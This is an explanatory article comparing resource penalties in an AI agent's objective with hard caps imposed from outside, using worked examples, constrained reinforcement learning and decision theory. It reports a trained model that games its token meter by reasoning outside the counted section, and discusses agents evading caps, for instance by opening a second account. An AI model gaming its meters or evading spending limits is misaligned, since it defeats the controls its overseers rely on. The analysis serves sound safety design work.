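# Limiting an AI agent's resource use: penalties in its objective versus hard caps imposed from outside

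## Two ways to limit what an agent spends

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. Its designers can limit the resources it uses, such as computing time, money or number of actions, in two broad ways. They can include a penalty for each unit used in the objective, so that the agent weighs resource use against results. Or they can impose a hard cap from outside, which the agent cannot exceed in exchange for better results.

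An agent's objective is a number that its choices tend to increase. Decision theorists call this number utility and assign it to outcomes. Engineers who train agents by trial and error call it reward and assign it to completed runs, for example 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure. Many current agents are language models that run in a loop, writing code, searching the web and calling other software until the job is done. These agents use processor time, paid services and tokens, which are the word fragments that language models read and write and that providers charge for.

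A resource budget is an allowance for one or more of the resources an agent uses. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives an example budget for a single job, with allowances of 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside software, 10 rounds of work, and $5 in external costs. In its scheme, the job ends as soon as any one allowance runs out.

### Why designers want limits

The everyday reason to limit an agent's spending is to control the bill. Ye and Tan describe an engineering team that deployed four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and the loop ran undetected for eleven days and cost $47,000. The system had no stop condition and no budget. Spending can also be high without such a fault. The trade news site TechRepublic, in *AI Agent Cloud Costs Are Making Enterprise Budgets Harder to Predict*, describes about 100 coding agents that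 used more than $1.3 million of OpenAI tokens in 30 days. Uber reportedly used up its annual budget for AI coding tools by April 2026, according to ISACA's *The Economics of AI*, and then introduced spending caps and an exception process for extra capacity. These are anecdotes, some second-hand, but they explain why so much of the practical work on budgets dates from the last two years.

Safety researchers came to the subject earlier and for a different reason. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) distinguished two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical AI with broad competence at or above human level). A "Sovereign" plans and acts on its own over the long term, while a task-based AGI carries out short-term goals that its users choose. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines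 a task-based AGI as one that receives orders of limited scope, so that it can fulfil each one "using bounded amounts of effort and resources". An order to make as many paperclips as possible is not limited in this way, because more effort always yields more paperclips. An order to paint one car pink seems to be.

Limiting an agent's resources is attractive because a system with modest jobs needs only modest means, so its designers can hold it to those. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky applied this to both material and cognitive powers. He also cautioned that greater power is useful for almost any goal, so designers would have to counter the tendency to seek it in many parts of the system at once.

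Giving an agent a bounded task doesn't by itself limit its effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of the sorcerer's apprentice from the Disney film, in which a broomstick has orders to fill a cauldron. The broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by a deadline, and 0 otherwise. Although no outcome is worth more than 1, the broomstick keeps adding water after the cauldron is full. It maximises expected utility, and it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera may be faulty or its memory corrupt. Each extra bucket raises the probability by a tiny amount, and nothing in the objective penalises adding one, so the broomstick continues until the workshop floods.

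A laxer decision rule solves only part of the problem. If the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it no longer has a reason to pour forever, but the rule still allows it to flood the workshop, because that plan also meets the threshold. (The flood is also a side effect, which a separate tool, the impact penalty, addresses directly.) With or without the laxer rule, the broomstick has neither a penalty for each bucket it uses nor a hard cap on its water.

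### A cost in the objective, or a limit on supply

Write *c* for the amount of a resource that the agent uses and *u(c)* for how good the result is at that level of use. To make each bucket count against the plan, the designer has the agent

maximise *u(c)* − *p*·*c*.

The term *p*·*c* is a **resource penalty**, a deduction for resource use that is part of the agent's own objective and that other gains can outweigh. The penalty per unit, *p*, is the **price**. At a price of 0.001 per bucket, the broomstick stops once the next bucket would add less than 0.001 to the probability of a full cauldron.

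To cut off the water, the designer has the agent

maximise *u(c)* subject to *c* ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the budget. If something outside the agent enforces *B*, whatever the agent would gain by exceeding it, the limit is a **hard cap**. With *B* set at 20 buckets, the broomstick pours 20. It pours all of them, because below the cap there is still nothing to count against a bucket.

Writing a limit into an objective with "subject to" does not enforce it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language-model agents to work within stated budgets. Two of their training objectives start as constrained problems, which maximise success while keeping the share of runs that overspend below a set level at every budget. For training, they convert the constraint into a penalty for overspending that rises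 or falls with how often the agent overspends. Lamb and colleagues therefore say that a strict budget in deployment still needs a cutoff.

### Shape and location

The terms "soft limit" and "hard limit" tend to conflate two distinctions. The first is whether the limit takes effect gradually as use increases or all at once at a threshold. The second is whether it is part of the agent's objective or imposed by the system around the agent. A limit in either place can be gradual or abrupt.

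| | In the agent's objective | Outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual cost** | A cost per token in the training reward | A metered bill from the provider |
| **Cliff** | A reward of −1 for any overspend | A process that the operating system kills at its limit |

For the gradual cost inside the objective there is a commercial example. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes how it trained the language model of that name with a deduction from the reward equal to

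min{*C*max, *k(b)*·*ℓ*/*L*},

where *ℓ* is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning and *L* is a fixed reference length. The price is *k(b)*, and it depends on an effort level *b* from 1 to 100 that appears in the prompt. It falls exponentially as the effort level rises, so a request for thorough work makes each token cheaper. Customers of the public service choose among levels 50, 75 and 100. The deduction also has a ceiling, *C*max. Past the length at which a run reaches that ceiling, further tokens cost nothing more.

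The reward of −1 comes from an objective that Lamb and colleagues call Gate-Neg and credit to the developers of the language model Kimi K3. A run within budget scores 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it fails. Any run over budget scores −1, even if it solved the task. This is a steep resource penalty rather than a hard cap, because nothing stops a run that goes over budget. An agent that maximises this reward will still risk overspending when its chance of success is high enough. If it has a probability *q* of solving the task within budget and will otherwise overspend, carrying on is worth *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. Giving up within budget is worth 0, so the agent carries on whenever *q* is above one half. Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 moves that threshold to nine tenths, but no finite penalty moves it to 1.

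DeepSeek also applies a gradual cost from outside the model, by charging customers for each token. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable skills for embodied agents, reports that on 8 October 2026 the company charged $1.20 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash at peak hours and $0.60 at other times. Output tokens therefore lower the model's reward during training and add to the customer's bill afterwards. The training formula contains no dollar prices, so the lower off-peak price gives the model no reason of its own to write more. A bill changes an agent's choices, and so works as a resource penalty, if the agent's objective counts money. It can also work as a cap if the account runs out of money and the provider stops answering.

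The Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* documents a limit on processor time with two levels. At the lower level, the operating system sends the program a warning signal every second, which the program can catch and keep working. At the upper level, the operating system sends a kill signal and the program ends. Agent software has cruder versions of this limit. All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compare let a developer set a maximum number of rounds and a time limit.

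Designers can also combine several of these methods. *BudgetThinker* (2025), a method for keeping a model's reasoning to a requested length, trains the model with a length reward that falls to zero when an answer exceeds its budget by a quarter. The software that runs the trained model also cuts off its reasoning at the limit, then allows 50 more tokens for a final answer.

Penalties and caps both depend on a **meter**, meaning whatever measures the agent's resource use, and a poor meter can undermine either. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a case from training in which the penalty counted only the tokens in the model's designated reasoning section. The model learned to close that section and continue reasoning in its final answer, so the measured count fell even though the model was not reasoning less.

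Caps have a timing problem instead. Ye and Tan point out that a model's token use is unpredictable and becomes visible only afterwards, so a cap that checks the total after each call can stop the agent one call too late. *BOSS* (2026), a method for generating and comparing several answers under a fixed token budget, checks before each call. Its ledger adds the most tokens the next call could use to the tokens already used, and allows the call only if the sum fits within *B*, so the total can never exceed the budget. The drawback is that the ledger will sometimes block a call that would have been short enough to fit.

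### A running example

A numerical example lets us compare the two kinds of limit exactly. Suppose a task yields a benefit of 12*c* − *c*² when the agent uses *c* units of a resource. The first unit adds 11, the second adds 9, and the gains keep shrinking until the sixth adds 1. A seventh would subtract 1. With no limit, the agent uses 6 units and produces a benefit of 36. The derivative of the benefit, 12 − 2*c*, is zero at *c* = 6.

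Suppose also that this resource use harms other people by *c*²/2. Perhaps the agent runs on shared machines and slows everyone else's work, a little at first and then badly. The agent's objective leaves this harm out. Counting it gives a total of

12*c* − *c*² − *c*²/2 = 12*c* − 1.5*c*²,

which rises at a rate of 12 − 3*c* and therefore peaks at 4 units. The best amount for everyone is 4, and the agent on its own goes to 6.

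| Units used | Benefit | Harm to others | Benefit minus harm | Benefit minus a price of 4 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 5 | 35 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 12 |

A penalty of 4 per unit corrects this. The agent now maximises 12*c* − *c*² − 4*c*, or 8*c* − *c*², which rises at a rate of 8 − 2*c* and peaks at 4 units. The penalty has to be 4 because the harm grows at a rate of *c* per unit, which is 4 at the best amount. At that amount, the penalty for using a little more equals the harm it would do.

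A cap of 4 units produces the same result as the penalty, with less calculation by the agent. The benefit rises until 6 units, so the agent uses all 4 that the cap allows. Under either limit, the task yields 32 and the harm to other people is 8, for a net total of 24.

The agent's own score is 16 under the penalty, which subtracts 16 from its benefit of 32, and 32 under the cap. But when the cap stops the agent, its benefit is still rising at a rate of 4 per unit, which economists call the cap's shadow price.

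So both limits lead the agent to use 4 units when the designer knows both curves, the meter is accurate and the agent cannot get around the limit. If any of these conditions fails, the two limits can lead to different levels of use. A penalty of 4 per unit may not keep the agent near 4 units when the task matters ten times as much, and a cap of 4 may not hold when the agent can open a second account.

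The agent may also want to get around the limit. In both versions of the example it would gain by doing so, either by avoiding a penalty of 16 or by using two more units, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued long ago that a capable system will treat outside constraints as problems to solve. The effect of a limit also depends on how much unfinished work is worth. In the example, two thirds of the resources the agent would have used deliver eight ninths of the benefit, but a database migration that halts two thirds of the way through may be worth less than one that never began.

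## When a penalty and a cap lead to the same choice

### The price behind a cap

In the running example, a cap of 4 units has a **shadow price** of 4, meaning that raising the cap would increase the agent's benefit at a rate of 4 per unit. The benefit rises at a rate of 12 − 2*c*, which is 12 − 8 = 4 at the cap. Raising the cap by a whole unit would add only 3, taking the benefit from 32 to 35, because the rate falls from 4 to 2 as *c* goes from 4 to 5.

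The shadow price is also the per-unit penalty that makes an uncapped agent stop at 4 units. An agent with a penalty of *p* per unit keeps using more as long as the added benefit exceeds the added penalty. It stops where 12 − 2*c* = *p*, or *c* = 6 − *p*/2, so a penalty of 4 gives 4 units. Likewise, a cap of 5 gives the same use as a penalty of 2, and a cap of 3 gives the same use as a penalty of 6. A cap of 6 or more is not binding, so its shadow price is zero, and an agent with no penalty also uses 6 units.

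There is a more general way to see why the two match. Suppose the designer removes the cap and charges a price λ on use beyond 4 units, but also pays the agent λ for each of the first 4 units that it leaves unused. The agent's score is then

12*c* − *c*² − λ(*c* − 4).

Mathematicians call this expression a Lagrangian and λ a Lagrange multiplier. For any amount within the cap, the added term is zero or a bonus, so the agent's best score can never be lower than 32, the best it could do under the cap. At λ = 0 its best score is 36, at λ = 2 it is 33, at λ = 4 exactly 32, and at λ = 6 it is 33 again. Each λ thus gives an upper bound on what the capped agent can achieve, and the search for the lowest bound is the dual problem. Here the lowest bound equals the capped result, so there is no "duality gap", and the λ that attains it is the shadow price. (The payment for unused units adds a constant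 4λ, or 16 at the shadow price. That is the whole difference between the agent's scores of 16 under the penalty and 32 under the cap, and a constant has no influence on what the agent chooses.)

Whether a penalty and a cap lead to the same choice depends on the shape of the problem. In *Position*, an argument about how to train neural networks under fixed requirements, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove a standard version of this result for minimising losses, which requires convex functions. For an agent that maximises a benefit, each further unit of resource must add no more benefit than the one before, the measure of resource use must be convex, and any blend of two options must itself be an option. Under these conditions, if a Lagrange multiplier exists at the capped optimum, using it as the penalty weight makes that same optimum a best choice without the cap.

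The amount chosen under the cap may not be the only best choice under the penalty. If each unit added exactly 5 in value, up to 10 units, a penalty of 5 per unit would make every amount from 0 to 10 equally good. The agent would use all 10 units if the penalty were slightly lower and none if it were slightly higher. With a cap of 4, it would still use 4. The penalty singles out one amount only when returns strictly diminish, as they do in the running example.

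### Plans that come whole

Suppose the agent can't adjust its use smoothly. It can do nothing, run plan B, which takes 4 units and is worth 6, or run plan C, which takes 6 units and is worth 12. Under a cap of 4 units, the agent can't run C, so it runs B, but no price per unit would make it choose B.

| Price per unit | Nothing | Plan B (6 − 4*p*) | Plan C (12 − 6*p*) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
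| 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | C |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | C |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | C |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | C or nothing |
| 3 | 0 | −6 | −6 | Nothing |

Plan B beats doing nothing only at penalty rates below 1.5, and it beats plan C only at rates above 3, so no rate makes the agent choose B. The agent runs C at rates below 2 and does nothing at rates above 2.

Setting the penalty rate to the shadow price doesn't reproduce the capped choice either. No plan uses 5 units, so raising the cap from 4 to 5 would gain the agent nothing. The shadow price is therefore zero, and at that price the agent runs C. There is also a duality gap, since the dual problem's lowest bound is 8, at λ = 2, while the capped agent gets 6.

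Choosing among whole plans doesn't always cause this problem. If B were worth 9, any price between 1.5 and 2.25 would select it. On a graph of value against use, draw a straight line from "nothing" to C, which passes through 8 at 4 units. Some price will select B if it lies above that line, but none will if it lies below. As Ramirez and colleagues put it, a fixed penalty can reach only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope.

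Their own example of the failure uses a continuous choice rather than separate plans. It minimises cos *x* while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit ε, for *x* between 0 and π/2. Here sin *x* can represent resource use and cos *x* the remaining error. With a limit of 0.5, the best permitted choice uses 0.5 and leaves an error of about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, where *c* is the penalty's weight. The best choice is then *x* = π/2, which uses 1, twice the limit, if *c* is below 1, and *x* = 0, which uses nothing, if *c* is above 1. The two choices tie when *c* is 1.

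Returns increase in this example. The first bit of use hardly lowers the error and each later bit lowers it more, so if some use lowers the error by enough to justify its penalty, full use is even better. The Lagrange multiplier at the limit is about 0.58, and the calculation from the running example would set the penalty rate to that value. But at that rate the agent uses 1. The slopes balance at the limit, as they should at an optimum, but the sum of error and penalty is higher there than anywhere else on the interval. A designer cannot easily check for this in advance, because learning the shape of the trade-off near the limit means solving the capped problem first.

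### Finding the price, and keeping the requirement

Even where a suitable penalty coefficient exists, the designer has to find it. In the running example, the designer could calculate the coefficient of 4 because the benefit curve was known. Ramirez and colleagues argue that in general a coefficient sets only the trade-off between two quantities, while training determines the level of each. The coefficient's effect also depends on the scale of the objective, so a value that works for one task may fail on another.

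To show how much trial and error it can take to match a cap with a penalty, researchers trained a small network to classify handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connection weights active. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Five more training runs, each splitting the remaining range of coefficients, gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%. The last result was slightly over the limit, but the search accepted anything within one percentage point of it. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training can meet the target in a single run, which takes under 2% longer than a run with a fixed coefficient.

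The experiment is better evidence that penalties are hard to tune than that they give worse results. All seven networks classified at least 99.96% of their training images correctly, so the badly chosen coefficients wasted training runs but barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy did suffer in a second experiment, where a simple classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed coefficients tried hit that target exactly. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next one up, 2.15, gave 75%, with 74% of the examples classified correctly. The adjustable coefficient settled at 1.83, hit the target, and reached 84% accuracy. The paper acknowledges that a finer grid might well have found a fixed coefficient that worked.

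Their remaining argument is that a cap makes accountability easier. Anyone can check a budget of 4 units against a log, and raising it to 5 is an open change to the rules. A penalty of 4 per unit doesn't hold the agent to any particular amount. Lowering it to 2 also raises the agent's use to 5 units, but the change looks like ordinary tuning. A requirement that was supposed to be non-negotiable is then traded against performance.

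Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to requirements of that kind. They accept that a penalty may describe the problem better when the quantity is a soft preference, one goal among several, or a stand-in with no clear threshold. The harm in the running example seems to be of this type. It grows steadily with use, and 4 units is just the point where the costs and benefits of using a little more balance, whereas a battery that holds 4 units would set a definite limit there.

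They also admit that a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. A designer who follows their advice therefore still needs a cutoff in deployment, as with Lamb and colleagues' agents.

### Limits on the average

The examples so far involve a single choice. For an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world, the usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the two together determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, possibly with some randomness. The version with limits is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use a form of it for tasks of fixed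 length. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the agent must

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *B*,

where E stands for the average over everything that can happen under the policy.

Because the limit applies to an average, single runs can exceed it. For example, a policy that runs plan C with probability two thirds and otherwise does nothing uses 4 units and is worth 8 on average. It satisfies the constraint and does better than plan B, but it uses 6 units in two runs out of three.

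*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a broad class of policies, the duality gap is zero and the constrained and penalised problems have the same set of best trade-offs. The theorem concerns limits on averages, so it allows a lottery between C and nothing, which attains the lowest bound of 8 exactly. A hard cap on each run forbids that lottery, which is why the gap of 2 between B's value and the bound remains.

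Even with no gap, the right price may not determine what the agent does. At a price of 2 per unit, always running C, using the lottery and never doing anything all score the same. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small task in which an agent moves between a base and two outposts. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the outposts, and from an outpost it can stay put or return. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the task, but rewarding time at the outposts with fixed weights does not. If both weights are below the value of time at the base, the agent returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one outpost is worth more than the other two places, the agent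 stays there for good. If all three places are worth the same, every policy scores the same, so the weights don't determine which one the agent follows.

The difficulty is common, because a problem without constraints always has a best policy that involves no randomness, while a constrained problem often needs some. A penalty that makes a randomised policy optimal must therefore make some deterministic policy equally good. Little randomness is needed, though. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for problems with finitely many states and actions and under a further technical condition, that an agent with *K* limits on average resource use never has to randomise in more than *K* states.

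### A price that adjusts itself

If the designer knows the budget but not the price, a simple rule can search for the price. After each round,

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (use − *B*)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls while the agent stays under it. Take the running example with *B* = 4 and η = 1, and start with no penalty. The agent uses 6 units, 2 too many, so the price rises to 2. Then it uses 5 and the price rises to 3, then 4.5 and 3.5, then 4.25 and 3.75. The price approaches 4 and use approaches 4 units, and nobody had to know the benefit curve. The agent has overspent in every round on the way, though, by 4 units altogether.

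With the indivisible plans, the price never settles under the same rule. Let η be 0.75. At a price of 0 the agent runs C, and the price rises to 1.5. C is still the best option, so the agent runs it again, and the price reaches 3. Now the agent does nothing, which brings the price back to 0, and the cycle repeats. Use averages 4 units and value averages 8, as in the lottery, and the agent never runs B.

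Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same switching in the outpost task. They prove that an agent that keeps updating its multipliers while it acts will satisfy the limits on long-run averages with probability one, provided that some policy could meet them with room to spare and a few technical conditions hold. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks as the step size does. An agent whose multipliers stop changing has no such guarantee. In the cycle above, the agent would run C forever if the multiplier were frozen at 1.5, and would stay idle if it were frozen at 3. They therefore make the multiplier part of what the agent observes, train the agent to respond well to every value, and keep updating the multiplier after training. The multiplier then serves as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements.

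The penalty also adjusts late, responding only after the agent has exceeded its budget, so it is too low at first and often too high by the time the agent is back within budget. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which presents a method for training agents such as simulated robots, describes the resulting swings between unsafe and overcautious behaviour. Lamb and colleagues use a similar rule to adjust the penalty when they train language-model agents.

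### Limits on every run

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) separates three kinds of budget that the literature tends to conflate: limits on the expected resource use of a run, the total use across all runs, and the actual use in each run. Only the third describes a robot's battery, because having used less power yesterday doesn't help when the battery is flat today. It also describes the token allowance for a single job.

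One of the paper's examples shows that the best action can depend on whether the limit applies to average cost or to each run. The budget is 0.5. A safe action always costs 0.5 and earns 0.5. A risky action earns 0.8 and costs either 0 or 1 with equal chance. Its average cost is 0.5, so an agent with a limit on average cost takes it every time. If going over budget instead ends the run with no reward, the risky action earns 0.8 only half the time, or 0.4 on average, so the agent should choose the safe one.

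With a limit on each run, the agent also needs to know how much of its budget remains. In another example, adapted from Chen and colleagues, the agent has the same budget of 0.5 and first takes a step that uses either 0 or 0.5, with equal chance. (In their version the higher amount is 1, which would exhaust the budget before the agent had anything to decide.) The agent then chooses between an action that uses nothing and is worth 0.5 and an action that uses 0.5 and is worth 1. It should take the action worth 1 if its budget is intact and the action worth 0.5 if nothing is left. This earns 0.75 on average and never exceeds the budget. An agent that cannot see its remaining budget must always make the same choice, and either choice earns 0.5 on average.

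A fixed penalty per unit also fails to reproduce this behaviour. The resource-heavy action adds 0.5 to the reward and 0.5 to resource use, so the agent always takes it when the penalty is below 1, exceeding the budget in half its runs, and never takes it when the penalty is above 1. A single penalty can't equal the budget's shadow price in both situations, because more budget is worth nothing to the agent that still has 0.5 and 1 per unit to the agent that has run out.

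The fix is to include the remaining budget in the state. The state then records both where the agent is and how much budget it has left, and the policy assigns an action to each combination. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that a problem enlarged in this way is equivalent to the original, and argues that the remaining budget is all the agent has to remember about its past spending. *Saute RL* (2022) uses the same method and points out that a policy trained this way can work with budgets of different sizes, because the full budget is only the starting value of one variable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), whose method learns from recorded data, notes that an agent with several kinds of cost can track a remaining budget for each.

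The repair makes the agent's problem much larger. Ye and Tan's example budget covers tokens, software calls, rounds of work and money. If the agent distinguished 100 levels of each, every state of the task would become 100 million states. Chen and colleagues prove that learning need not become that much harder, because the resources an action uses don't depend on how much budget is left, so the agent can learn about resource use at every budget level at once. But planning does become that much harder, since their computation grows exponentially with the number of limits. They trace this to the difficulty of the knapsack problem with several constraints.

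An agent can also earn money as well as spend it, so the timing of a spending limit matters. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes work by McMahan and Zhu on "anytime" constraints, which the running total must satisfy at every step. Such a constraint is the same as a limit on the whole run if the resource can only run down, but it is stricter for an agent that trades, because the agent can't exceed the limit now and make up the difference with income it expects later.

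### Penalties that begin at the limit

A designer who prefers penalties can get much closer to a cap by penalizing only the excess. Suppose the first 4 units carry no penalty and each unit beyond them carries a penalty of *m*. Plan C, which exceeds the limit by 2 units, then scores 12 − 2*m*, while plan B scores 6. The agent runs B once *m* exceeds 3, whereas no uniform penalty per unit could make it choose B. In the running example, any *m* of at least 4 holds the agent at exactly 4 units, because the marginal benefit beyond that point is below 4 per unit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism and count them among the sound methods for constrained problems.

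This penalty has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from zero to *m*. Training methods that follow slopes work better with smooth functions, so a common choice is to square the excess. Belouadah and colleagues do this in *CSPO*. In the running example, let the penalty be (*m*/2)(*c* − 4)² for use above 4 units. The agent stops where 12 − 2*c* = *m*(*c* − 4), and solving for *c* gives

*c* = 4 + 4/(*m* + 2).

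With *m* = 2 the agent uses 5 units, with *m* = 38 it uses 4.1, and with *m* = 398 it uses 4.01. It never gets down to 4. A squared excess has a slope of zero at the limit, so the first sliver of overspending costs next to nothing, while the agent's benefit at that point is still rising at a rate of 4. Only as *m* grows without bound does the overspending disappear. (Plans B and C escape the problem, because the agent has no option just past 4 units.)

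Adding the shadow price to the squared penalty removes the leak. If the objective subtracts 4 for each unit as well as the squared penalty, the agent stops at exactly 4 units for any positive *m*, because the price supplies the slope that the squared term lacks. The augmented Lagrangian method combines the two and estimates the price as it runs. In the cosine and sine example, Ramirez and colleagues found that plain updates to the multiplier made it oscillate or get stuck at one end. Damped updates, which are mathematically equivalent to the augmented method, reached the right answer at all eight limits they tried.

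When outcomes are uncertain, even the penalty with a kink can need an arbitrarily large coefficient. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the reward and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running 1 unit over the limit. The agent gains by taking it unless *m* exceeds 1,000. If the chance is one in a million, *m* has to exceed a million. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that, for penalties that apply only to runs over the limit, an infinite coefficient yields a policy under which no run exceeds the limit.

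With a finite coefficient, a designer can limit both the average excess and the chance of overspending. Both limits depend on how much the agent could gain by ignoring the budget, which is the best average reward without any limit minus the best average reward when every run must comply. With plans B and C, this gain is 12 − 6 = 6. If the penalty charges *m* per unit of excess, the average excess is at most the gain divided by *m*, so a charge of 100 keeps it to 0.06 units or less. If the penalty instead charges for all of a run's use once it goes over budget, the chance of overspending stays below a chosen level when the coefficient equals the gain divided by the product of the budget and that level. With a budget of 4, a coefficient of 150 is enough for a 1% chance and 1,500 is enough for a 0.1% chance, though these values are often far higher than necessary. A coefficient that was large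 enough for one task may be too small for another where the agent could gain more by overspending.

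## Why large stakes can outweigh a fixed penalty

In the running example, a penalty of 4 per unit stops the agent at 4 units because a fifth would add only 3 to the benefit. If the task matters ten times as much, the fifth unit adds 30 and the penalty for using it is still 4, so the agent uses it.

Let a **stakes factor** *k* multiply the benefit, so that the agent maximises *k*(12*c* − *c*²) − 4*c*. It stops where *k*(12 − 2*c*) = 4, or

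*c* = 6 − 2/*k*.

That is 4 units at *k* = 1, 5 units at *k* = 2 and 5.8 units at *k* = 10. Only the ratio of benefit to penalty affects the choice, so making the task ten times as important has the same effect as cutting the penalty per unit from 4 to 0.4.

If the penalty applies only to use above a limit, the agent will still exceed the limit once the stakes are large enough. Suppose the first 4 units carry no penalty and each unit beyond them carries a penalty of 5. When *k* = 1, the agent uses 4 units. Once *k* passes 1.25, the benefit at 4 units is rising by more than 5 per unit, so the agent uses 6 − 2.5/*k* units, which is 5.75 at *k* = 10.

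A flat fine of 10 for any use above 4 units still works at higher stakes, but then fails completely. Going from 4 units to 6 adds 4*k* to the benefit, so the fine deters the agent as long as *k* is below 2.5. Above that, the agent accepts the fine and goes straight to 6, because the fine doesn't increase with further use.

| Stakes factor *k* | Price of 4 on every unit | Charge of 5 per unit above 4 | Fine of 10 for exceeding 4 | Hard cap of 4 |
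|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 5.17 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 5.75 | 6 | 4 |

All three penalties work at *k* = 1 and fail at *k* = 10. The designer can enlarge them, and a charge or fine of slightly more than 40 would keep the agent at 4 units even at *k* = 10. In general, the charge or fine has to exceed 4*k*, so the designer needs an upper bound on how much any task could matter. A hard cap works without that bound, but its shadow price also grows to 4*k*, which gives the agent more reason to want a higher cap.

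Using more than 4 units is sometimes right. If the task really is worth ten times as much to everyone, and the harm to others is still *c*²/2, the best amount rises to about 5.7 units. A penalty of 4 per unit then leads the agent to use close to that amount. The penalty fails if the limit is supposed to hold whatever the benefit, or if the agent's objective exaggerates what the task is worth.

### Small chances of very large payoffs

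Even a small chance of a very valuable result can outweigh a fixed penalty. Suppose that exceeding 4 units gives the agent a one-in-a-million chance of a result worth *V*. The expected gain is *V*/1,000,000, so the agent will accept a penalty of 10 if *V* is above 10 million. Raising the penalty to 10,000 only raises the threshold for *V* to 10 billion. If the objective has no upper limit, then for any fixed penalty and any probability above zero, some possible result is valuable enough to outweigh the penalty.

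Philosophers call the general form of this problem recklessness. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. They show that ranking options by expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper bound. If value is unbounded, then for any sure payoff and any probability *p*, some other payoff is worth more than 1/*p* times as much, so a chance *p* of getting it has the higher expected value.

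In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

A fixed penalty per trade wouldn't stop an agent that maximises expected years from making these trades. If the penalty were equivalent to 1,000 years, an agent that looked one trade ahead would refuse, since the first trade gains it only about 9 years. An agent that looked four trades ahead would expect 9,960 years against a total penalty of 4,000, and would start trading.

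An agent that considers a broad enough range of possible environments may be unable to compare its options at all. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) considers an idealised agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. If its utility is unbounded, computable and dependent only on what it perceives, the sums that define expected utility don't converge. A penalty can't help, because there is no expected benefit to subtract it from. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown, in a similar setting, that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded. No existing agent sums over every computable environment, so these results describe a limiting case. De Blanc lists several possible solutions, including using a smaller set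 of environments, and suggests that the simplest may be to bound the utility function.

### Bounding the benefit

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, build a bound into their proposal for a cautious AI. They give the agent the utility function

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* is a penalty and *μ* sets the penalty's weight. Their *R* measures the agent's effect on the world rather than its resource use, but the structure is the same. To keep the agent from accepting a large penalty in exchange for a large gain, they want *u* to have a maximum that the agent can come close to without much difficulty. They leave *R* unbounded.

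Both conditions on *u* matter. Its maximum limits how much any plan can gain, and if the agent can get close to that maximum using few resources, using more can add only a little.

Bounding an agent's utility doesn't by itself make the agent stop. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) describes the broom from the cauldron example as 99.9% certain that the cauldron is full, yet still using spare resources to raise that probability slightly. A penalty on resource use stops the broom only if it outweighs these small gains.

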